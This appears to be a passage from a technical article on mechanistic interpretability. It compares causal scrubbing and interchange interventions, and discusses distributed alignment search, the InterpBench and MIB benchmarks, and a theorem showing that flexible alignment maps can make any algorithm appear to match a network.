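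### Missing parts, correlated features and vague steps

Neither test can distinguish two features that have the same value on every input in the dataset. Causal scrubbing would make the same replacements for both, and an interchange intervention would predict the same outputs. Even if the features are only imperfectly correlated, mistaking one for the other may lower the score only a little. In the parenthesis checker, correcting the hypothesis about what the count heads detect raised the score only from 88 to 93 per cent.

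An explanation can also look complete because it leaves out parts that work against each other. A network may use a rule of thumb that isn't always appropriate, along with other parts that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing parts only hurt performance. Redwood Research gives the example of heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the name that the name mover heads copy.

Suppose the rule adds 10 to the right answer's score, an inhibitory part subtracts 3, and a third part adds 3, for a total of 10. A researcher who has found only the rule would also expect 10, and if scrubbing removes both of the other contributions, the score will still be 10. The explanation passes even though it misses two mechanisms, one of which helps the network.

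Separating parts that normally vary together can have a similar effect. If two sources of noise each have a variance of 1 and always rise and fall together, their sum has a variance of 4. If scrubbing draws them from different inputs, the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed network is then less noisy than the real one, which can make up for a missing part elsewhere. Something similar probably happened when the depth head's score rose from 77 to 84 per cent after the researchers split its input into more pieces.

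Other false passes come from reading too much into a vague step. One of the artificial graphs takes two digits from 1 to 9, x and y, and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The explanation that it checks whether x is greater than y had an error of 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

The two checks give the same result for all positive numbers, and the explanation used a single node for the whole comparison, so it didn't specify how the graph computes it. In that sense the explanation is true, but a reader could easily conclude that the graph compares the digits directly. The difference would matter if the inputs later included negative numbers. For example, 2 is greater than −1, but 1/2 isn't less than 1/(−1).

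The hypothesis "this part sorts the list" is compatible with every sorting algorithm. Causal scrubbing can distinguish one algorithm from the others if the researcher gives that algorithm's steps their own nodes.

### Errors that only one of the tests detects

Vagueness is a bigger problem for causal scrubbing than for interchange interventions. The extreme case is the hypothesis that every site in the network holds the entire input, which always passes scrubbing because it allows activations to be replaced only with identical ones.

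An interchange intervention can reject this hypothesis in the network that stores x + y at site L and then adds z. If L held the entire input, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (4, 5, 7) should change the output to 16, the total for the second input, but the network outputs 12.

Interchange interventions also avoid cancellation, because the tester compares the network's output with the algorithm's after each swap. The XOR network and an algorithm that returns the second bit disagree on 10 and 11 even without a swap.

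Their weakness is that a tester who swaps one variable at a time can miss how variables work together. Suppose a network checks whether a number is between 5 and 10. It makes the same check in five separate parts and takes a majority vote. A false explanation gives the parts different jobs:

- Two parts check only that the number is at least 5.
- Two parts check only that it is at most 10.
- One part checks both.
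- The output is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed.

Swapping one part never changes the output of the network or the algorithm. In the network, the other four parts still agree. In the algorithm, at least four checks still succeed if the number is in the range, and at least two still fail if it isn't. (If the swapped part is one of a pair that fails, the other member of the pair and the part that checks both limits still fail.) Every swap of one part therefore gives the predicted output, so the IIA is 100 per cent.

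Swapping two parts together exposes the mistake. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 7, and we swap both parts that supposedly check whether the input is at least 5. In the algorithm, those two checks now succeed, and the two checks for at most 10 also succeed, so the output should be "yes". In the network, only two of the five parts vote for "yes", so the output is "no".

Causal scrubbing rejects this explanation because it replaces the activations of all five parts at once. Suppose the only inputs are 1, 7 and 18. When the input is 7, each of the first four parts has an even chance of getting its activation from a number outside the range, and the network gives the wrong answer in 5 out of 16 runs.

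Like interchange interventions, causal scrubbing accepts algorithms with extra steps that never affect the output, because it compares only outputs. A tester with an explicit translation from activations to variables could catch such algorithms by checking each step's immediate effect on the next. But if a network runs two copies of a mechanism and averages them, a step-by-step check may accept an explanation that mentions only one copy.

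| False explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Every site holds the entire input | Fails | Passes |
| The XOR network outputs the second bit | Fails | Passes if the tester compares averages |
| The five voting parts make different checks | Passes if the tester swaps one part at a time | Fails |
| A site holds B, when it holds a feature A that always equals B | Passes | Passes |
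| The algorithm has extra steps that never affect the output | Passes | Passes |

Treeification, which gives every path its own copy of the input, also lets causal scrubbing reject some explanations that pass an interchange test. One of causal scrubbing's developers preferred to describe this as making the method more expressive rather than stricter. For example, a researcher can claim that a head in the first layer matters only to one particular head in the second layer.

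Both descriptions seem right. A tester could run interchange interventions on a redrawn graph with a copy for each path, although testers don't normally do so.

### Networks trained to pass the test

Artificial graphs help researchers find ways a false explanation can pass a test, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks. To measure that, researchers need trained networks whose algorithms they know. They can create these with interchange intervention training (IIT), the method Geiger and colleagues used to make swaps succeed in BERT.

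In IIT, researchers choose the algorithm and the alignment first, then train the network to match them. With N and A as in the formula for IIA, training reduces

IIT loss = Σ Loss(N(b, s), A(b, s))

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on inputs without swaps, so that the network also learns the task.

A network can score perfectly on this measure without computing its output as intended. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that IIT never swaps the parts of the network outside the alignment. They consider a three-part network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one part.

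Suppose that part does compute 3x + 2, but the other two parts compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the first part gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as predicted. The IIA is 100 per cent. But if we swap only the part that computes x, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though that part supposedly plays no role.

Causal scrubbing would normally accept this explanation as well. It takes the values of all a node's unimportant inputs from the same random example, so x and −x still cancel. It would reject the explanation if the tester drew those values from separate examples. Whether the explanation is false depends on what the researcher meant, because the two extra parts matter individually but not together.

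Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such parts. If u is a part outside the alignment and N_u(b, s) is the network's output after a swap at u,

strictness loss = Σ Loss(N_u(b, s), right answer for b)

One study compared ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT) with a stricter version on 16 small transformers, using algorithms from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformer weights. With ordinary IIT, every network reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent on validation data, but swapping activations outside the intended circuit often changed the answer. With the strict version, those swaps had little effect.

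This is good evidence that a trained network can have perfect IIA even when the test misses real computation elsewhere in the network. It doesn't show how common the problem is in normally trained networks, because ordinary training doesn't reward passing swaps at chosen sites.

The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 transformers. One implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2, and the others implement Tracr programs. Tracr's own transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero. The retrained ones have weights much more like those of an ordinary network, so they test circuit-search methods more fairly.

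Even these networks may not match their intended algorithms exactly. Mean-ablating the parts outside the circuit had no effect, but zero-ablating them sometimes did. The strict training allows this because an outside part can contribute the same constant on every input, like the component in the earlier example that always outputs 10, so swapping its activations between inputs changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits might not be entirely true, but note that researchers generally consider zero ablation unreliable. The networks are also very small, and each performs only one task.

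### Two accounts of the same network

Nobody chooses the algorithm a network learns in ordinary training, so researchers can disagree about it even when the network is tiny. A good example is a set of networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. There are 120 permutations of five items. Each network receives two of them and must give the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one and then the other. Mathematicians call this multiplication in the group S₅.

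Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that a network with one hidden layer does this by multiplying matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that the matrix for a combination is the product of the two separate matrices. According to this account, the network does three things:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
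2. Its hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

A lot of evidence supported this explanation. The traces from two representations, one with 4 × 4 matrices and one that only records whether a permutation is odd or even, explained about 85 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Deleting the component of the hidden activations that matched the 4 × 4 version of ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Replacing the hidden neurons with the exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

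Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that a typical neuron responds the same way to every permutation in certain large sets, called cosets. One coset contains all the permutations that move the first item to position 5.

To see how a network could use these sets, suppose a neuron helps determine whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. The permutation that acts first moves item 1 to some position k, and the other must then move the item at position k to position 5. The neuron assigns each possible k a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, for one permutation and the opposite number for the other. The two numbers add up to 0 exactly when the positions match.

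The network's nonlinear function, a ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0, so a negative sum looks like a match. The network therefore needs more neurons with other values, such as one with all the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of item and position identify the permutation.

### Which tests separated the accounts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. They proved that if a network scores each answer by how many cosets it shares with the right answer, the scores will also correlate with the traces. The same neurons matter under both accounts, so removing them can't show which account is right. They found no sign of the matrix lookup or the matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of odd and even permutations.

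Changes that broke the network in a specific way were more informative. If matching numbers have to add up to 0, reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden layer should do no harm, but reversing only one should severely reduce accuracy. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when both were reversed and fell to 0 when only one was.

The most striking experiment replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which treats positive and negative sums alike. Under the coset account, each neuron should then detect mismatches better, since negative sums no longer look like matches. One would normally expect changing a trained network's nonlinear function to ruin it, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

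Causal abstraction inspired these experiments, but they aren't interchange interventions or causal scrubs. Lawrence Chan, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the matrix account, ran a scrubbing test on group multiplication but gave no result for it in the comments on Redwood Research's post.

The coset account was also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices are there, but they shuffle a small set of vectors in the network's weights. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the set usually consists of five evenly spaced vectors, b₁ to b₅, and each permutation rearranges them just as it rearranges five items.

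This explains what both groups saw. A neuron measures one of the shuffled vectors along a fixed direction, a. There are only five vectors, so the neuron can take only five values. The permutations that put the same vector in that place form a coset, and they all give the same value.

We can also use this structure to see why the network gets the right answer. For inputs x and y and a possible answer z, let g be the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place only if z is correct. Let aᵢ be the measurement of bᵢ along a. In the case of five vectors, Wu and colleagues' formula for the output simplifies, up to scaling, to

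score(z) = constant − Σ max(0, a_g(i) − aᵢ)

where the sum runs over the five vectors. If z is correct, g(i) = i and every term is 0. If z is wrong and the five measurements are all different, at least one term is positive, so the score is lower.

The formula also explains the absolute-value result. The differences a_g(i) − aᵢ always sum to 0, so the positive and negative ones balance. Replacing max(0, d) with |d| therefore doubles the gap between the right answer and every wrong one. When a network is already this confident, doubling the gap roughly squares its tiny loss, which is broadly consistent with the drop Stander and colleagues measured.

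Wu and colleagues tested the accounts differently, by trying to turn each one into a proof. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For a given input, it then calculates the right answer's lead in score over the other answers in the idealised network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right on that input.

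Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives its exact accuracy, so a proof is useful only if it takes less computation. Proofs based on the new explanation were three times faster than checking every pair, and they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the S₅ networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations without doing something close to checking every input.

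That is strong evidence that the earlier accounts were incomplete, but it doesn't make everything in them false. Both the matrices and the cosets remain in the new explanation as descriptions of the same structure. For the other 55 per cent of networks, a weak guarantee could mean that the network works differently, or only that the program overestimates the possible difference.

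## Distributed alignment search: learning where a variable is stored

Every alignment so far has paired a variable with whole parts of a network, such as a neuron, a head or the activation at one position. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to store each variable in its own part. Researchers proposed in the 1980s that networks represent concepts as patterns across many neurons, with each neuron contributing to several patterns. If a network stores a variable this way, swapping a few of the neurons leaves part of the variable at its base value, and swapping all of them changes other variables too. The swap can therefore fail even though the network computes the variable.

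*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this. The tester still proposes the algorithm, but a training process finds the directions in the activation that hold each variable.

### A variable spread over two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that computes AND. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, it has two hidden units:

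- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so every answer is right.

Suppose a tester pairs p with h₁ and q with h₂. On a base input where only q is true, the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94). On a source input where both are true, they are (0.60, 1.28). Giving the base input the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". But swapping in the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". This is one of two failures among the 32 possible swaps.

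The weights in this network rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so the tester can undo the rotation by using new coordinates:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Apart from rounding, y₁ equals p and y₂ equals q. The base activation becomes (0, 1) and the source activation becomes (1, 1). Replacing y₁ in the base with the source's value gives (1, 1), which rotates back to hidden units of (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. All 32 swaps now succeed, so the hypothesis was correct and the earlier failures came from the wrong alignment.

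### How the search works

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS finds one as follows:

1. The tester chooses a site in the network and records its activation on a base input and a source input.
2. An orthogonal matrix R rotates both activations. (Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so they don't stretch or squash anything.)
3. The first k coordinates of the rotated source activation replace those of the rotated base activation.
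4. The inverse of R rotates the result back, and the network computes its output from there.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring this output closer to the one the algorithm predicts, and the process repeats with other pairs of inputs.

If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the new activation is

h_new = R⁻¹ [P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b]

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I − P does the reverse. Training then looks for the R that minimises

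DAS loss = Σ Loss(N_R(b, s), A(b, s))

where N_R(b, s) is the network's output after the rotated swap. This looks almost the same as the loss for interchange intervention training, but that method changes the network to fit the algorithm. In DAS, the network's weights stay frozen and only R changes. To align several variables at once, the tester gives each one its own block of coordinates and its own source input.

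DAS is much faster than testing every group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every set of 32 of the 768 neurons in one BERT activation would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, whereas DAS took 18 minutes.

The tester still has to choose the site and the number of coordinates, though later variants automate some of these choices. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), Boundless DAS also learns how many coordinates a variable needs, MDAS trains the swap to leave other attributes unchanged, and HyperDAS uses a second network to pick the site. *PLOT* (2026) uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two sets of items, to shortlist layers, and then tests swaps in those layers.

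All these methods turn the test partly into a search. R can have millions of entries, and training adjusts them to make swaps succeed, so a high IIA might come from the training rather than from anything the network normally does. The tester therefore needs to measure IIA on pairs of inputs that were not used to train R or to choose the layer and k. The tester can also use control tasks, running the same search where there should be nothing to find, such as in an untrained network, to see how high the score gets.

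### Hierarchical equality

The first experiment used the task described earlier, in which the correct output is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues trained ordinary three-layer networks on this task instead of writing the weights by hand. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, even on objects absent from training.

Three algorithms solve the task perfectly. One stores whether each of the two pairs matches. Another stores only whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step.

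| Stored variables | DAS, 16 neurons | DAS, 32 neurons | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 99% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 49% | 50% |

*IIA in the first layer, using half as many coordinates per variable as there are neurons. Chance is about 50 per cent.*

The hypotheses in the first two rows are compatible, since a network that stores both results also stores the first. The third row is the serious alternative, and it stays at chance. By the third layer, all three hypotheses are close to chance.

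The researchers computed the DAS scores on the same pairs they used to train the rotation. That probably matters little, because a 16 × 16 matrix has few entries compared with 640,000 training pairs. The comparison with groups of neurons is a bit unfair, because the search covered only groups of neighbouring neurons. When the researchers converted the learned rotation into the nearest alignment with individual neurons, that alignment scored 73 per cent, better than anything the search had found.

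Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough untrained network contains directions that happen to change the output as the hypothesized algorithm predicts, and DAS can find them.

They then checked whether the coordinates for "the first pair matches" held that fact or held the two objects, which a later layer could compare. Swapping both objects would also swap the result of the comparison, so a perfect IIA would be consistent with either possibility. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one within the coordinates it had found, looking for the identity of the first object. The second rotation's IIA was only about 51 per cent, so the network seems to store the result of the comparison.

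The same check gave the opposite answer for BERT on the negation task from the 2020 experiment. DAS reached 100 per cent IIA in the ninth layer for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another, *lexrel*, for which word is more general. This was far better than the 2020 result, although this version of BERT had different extra training. But inside the coordinates for *lexrel*, the second rotation could swap the identity of a single word with up to 98 per cent IIA. The coordinates held the two words, and later layers could work out the relation between them. The perfect score alone would have suggested that BERT had already computed the relation.

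### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and instructed it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca got 85 per cent of the answers right.

With 4,096 numbers in each activation, trying every possible k would have been impractical, so the researchers developed Boundless DAS. It replaces the fixed k with two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, that training can move. Rotated coordinate i takes a share mᵢ of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

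mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 100. If β is 50, coordinate 90 takes about 47 per cent of its value from the source. If β is 1, it takes nearly all of it. Training starts with a large β, so that small movements of the boundaries make a difference, and gradually reduces it. At the end, every share becomes either 0 or 1.

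The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task. For the range $3.50 to $8.50, they work like this:

- Lower bound: store whether the amount is above $3.50, then check the upper bound at the end.
- Both bounds: store whether the amount is above $3.50 and whether it is below $8.50.
- Midpoint: store $6.00, then check whether the amount is within $2.50 of it.
- Range: store the two limits together as one variable, then compare the amount with them.

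| Algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Both bounds | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | about 60% |
| Range | 72% | about 60% |

*Highest score at any of the layers and positions tested in Alpaca.*

The two boundary algorithms did far better than a random rotation, and the other two did only slightly better. The lower-bound score is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap can sometimes correct a mistake by chance.

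Several controls support the positive result. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 95 per cent. The IIA was 83 per cent when they added irrelevant text before the instructions, and also when they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". Both results were close to Alpaca's accuracy on those prompts.

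These checks were important because the same search on a randomly initialised model of the same size reached an IIA of up to 69 per cent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 per cent. The researchers even found directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the random model's alignment fell to an IIA of 0 on every new range, context and answer format, whereas Alpaca's IIA hardly changed.

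The case against the midpoint and range algorithms is weaker. The search covered only positions from the first digit of the amount onwards, and the price range comes earlier in the prompt. Alpaca might store the range at those earlier positions and use it from there. A rotation can also miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How Llama adds months

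Researchers now use DAS to settle specific disagreements about language models. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether models compare measurements through separate cues for the numbers and the units. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August.

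Earlier work found that language models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle. This suggests that Llama might move six steps around the circle from August to February. Alternatively, it might first add 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

The researchers first used DAS to find where Llama stores the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. In one swap, the base question asks for the month two months after April and the source question starts from October, so replacing the starting month should change the answer to December. At the last token of the prompt, swaps of either input had an IIA above 95 per cent just before the MLP in layer 18. Immediately after that MLP, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points and the IIA for the answer rose to nearly 100 per cent, so the calculation seems to happen in that MLP. The results for weekdays,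 hours and ordinary addition were very similar.

Both hypotheses fit those results. To distinguish between them, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks, using the coordinates that DAS had found for each task's answer. If Llama adds 8 and 6, putting the activation for "six months after August" into an addition prompt should make the model output 14. If Llama only moves around the circle, that activation should not encode 14.

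Llama output the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting those where it added 100 and said, for example, 114 instead of 14. It never output a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers in the addition prompt. In the other direction, the activation for "6 + 8 =" made Llama answer "February" to questions about months. Such swaps succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time across months, weekdays and hours.

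This is much stronger evidence than the IIA within each task, because training had never rewarded swaps between tasks. Llama's mistakes are further evidence. It answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less but only 55 per cent when the answer wrapped around to the next year, which is hard to explain if it is moving around a circle. When it got a month wrong, the swap often showed that it had the right sum but had failed to convert it to a month.

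The researchers also found that 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer 18 MLP, do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. These neurons track the sum in cycles with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. The study covers only one model and doesn't explain how Llama turns a sum of 14 into February.

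### How models choose pronouns

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) studies a case where several mechanisms might operate at once. A text introduces an engineer as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then leaves a blank where a pronoun should refer to the engineer. People almost never choose the wrong pronoun, but adding one sentence about another person reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83 to 51 per cent.

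The three hypotheses were that the model retrieves the pronoun that the text attached to the engineer (binding), repeats the most recent pronoun (recency), or uses the pronoun it associates with engineers in general (stereotype). In the example, these hypotheses predict "they", "she" and perhaps "he", respectively. The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each hypothesis at every second layer.

| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
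|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 78% | 74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 94% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 76% | 84% |

*IIA at the best layer for each hypothesis, in four of the six models.*

These scores don't show that each model has three separate mechanisms. The hypotheses often predict the same pronoun, so directions that encode one hypothesis's variable could also score well for another's. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same examples they used to compute the scores, so the scores are somewhat too high.

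In a more useful test, Trinley and colleagues froze each learned rotation and tried it on three datasets, each designed to separate one mechanism from the other two. In Gemma, the recency rotation scored 99 per cent on one dataset, 12 per cent on another and 0 on the third. The binding and stereotype rotations usually did well or badly on the same datasets, and Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two mechanisms overlap. So there is good evidence for a distinct recency mechanism, but not for three cleanly separate mechanisms.

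The study's headline result is that a combination of the three mechanisms explains 91 to 99.5 per cent of behaviour. This figure measures how closely a simple formula reproduces the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they", not IIA, and it comes from swapping whole activations without a learned rotation. It is also quite easy to score well on this measure. A formula with binding alone scored between 70 and 98 per cent, even though binding added little to the full formula and made it slightly worse in some models.

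### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares DAS with other ways of locating a variable, using the same models, algorithms and pairs of inputs for each. The benchmark provides separate training and tuning data, and keeps one test set hidden from anyone who submits a method.

The simplest alternative swaps the whole activation vector. Three others learn which features to swap, choosing from a fixed set: individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents an activation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

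| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole vector | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

*IIA in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first column is for simple multiple-choice questions.*

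DAS had the best average in nearly every comparison. Mueller and colleagues weren't surprised, because DAS uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions, while the other methods can only choose from directions they already have. They treat DAS as a target for less supervised methods. Autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which is more surprising because researchers had developed autoencoders largely to find better units than neurons.

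A high score at the best layer can be easy to get. When the variable was the right answer rather than its position, swapping the whole vector scored 100 per cent at some layer in both Llama and Gemma, so DAS could not score higher. The average over layers separates the methods better, but it also includes layers where the network may not store the variable.

The clearest failure is on the carried digit. In 17 + 25, the 7 and the 5 make 12, so a 1 carries to the tens. Replacing that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Every method performed at chance in Gemma, and even DAS reached only 65 per cent at Llama's best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it non-linearly. Later results from Feucht and colleagues favour the first explanation for Llama, because a network that tracks a sum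 in several cycles at once may not need to carry anything.

A follow-up competition suggests that DAS can be improved. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 84 per cent. The one extension the team tested on the carried digit brought no such gain, scoring 53 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that a more flexible method might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and they call for more controls to tell the two apart.

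## How flexible the map from network to algorithm may be

An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new coordinates. The rotation in DAS is one example, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear, so a tester could in principle use any invertible function.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this much freedom, and under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map matches the two. Passing the test therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses.

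### The theorem

The proof needs five assumptions:

- Countable inputs: someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and digital images.
- Input-injective layers: different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Output-surjective layers: at every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the network clearly prefer it.
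- Enough room: the network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
- Correct answers: the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, even though it looks the most demanding because functions such as the ReLU can discard information. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice.

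The theorem covers every swap or combination of swaps that uses values from real inputs. It also covers the algorithm's intermediate variables. A tester could decode them from the new coordinates and find them correct, so checking each step as well as the final output gives no protection.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Give every activation that can reach the layer new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation.
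2. Consider what a swap produces, which is a set of coordinates that come from different inputs. If no unswapped activation has that combination, the map's inverse can send it anywhere.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output for that combination. This is always possible, because each coordinate reveals where it came from.
4. Send the combination to an unused activation that makes the network give that output.

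There are always enough unused activations, because if one activation makes the network clearly prefer some output, all the activations very close to it do too, and there are infinitely more of these than there are combinations to place.

### A map that does the adding itself

A small example shows what is wrong with such a map. Suppose a network adds three digits from 1 to 9 and has computed the total by a certain layer. The activation at that layer is a pair of numbers, the total and the three digits written side by side. For the input (1, 2, 3) it is (6, 123), and for (4, 5, 7) it is (16, 457). The later layers output the total and ignore the second number.

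The hypothesis is that this layer holds S = x + y and the network adds z afterwards. This seems plainly false, because the network does no more adding after this layer. But we can define an alignment map with coordinates u and v that both equal the code on every ordinary input. It maps the activation (6, 123) to (123, 123), and (16, 457) to (457, 457). We pair u with S and leave v as the spare.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source. Swapping u gives (457, 123), and the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. On ordinary inputs u and v are always equal, so we can choose which activation this mixed pair maps to. We choose (12, 457123), and the network outputs 12. If we do the same for every other mixed pair, the IIA is 100 per cent.

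We, not the network, calculated 4 + 5 + 3 when we chose where to map the pair. If we mapped it to (13, 457123) instead, the same network would appear to implement an algorithm that stores y + z.

No linear map can do this. With a linear map, a swap changes the network's output by a fixed multiple of the change in the total plus a fixed multiple of the change in the code. The code gives x ten times as much weight as y, so the map can count x and y equally only by ignoring the code. But then z counts as much as x and y, and the prediction fails.

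### What happens when the maps are learned

By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but training may not be able to find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest selects individual neurons, and the second is the linear map that DAS normally uses. The third is a RevNet, a neural network that can also run exactly in reverse. Adding layers or neurons to a RevNet lets it represent more complicated maps.

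The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the IIA for both algorithms that store comparisons fell substantially by the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiment. A tester would normally conclude that the comparisons had become hard to find in that layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

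The most complex maps also scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where chance is about 50 per cent. These scores are for swaps not used in training, so the maps hadn't just memorised examples. As the networks learned the task, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. This seems to contradict the theorem, probably because the RevNet wasn't powerful enough. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the RevNet scored above 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55 per cent, even on the training data. The network being tested had very similar activations for inputs with the same comparison results, so a map would have to make extremely fine distinctions to recover the object.

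The most worrying result comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. In this task there are three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Two algorithms solve it:

- And-Or-And stores whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then checks whether either is true.
- And-Or stores whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then checks that both are true.

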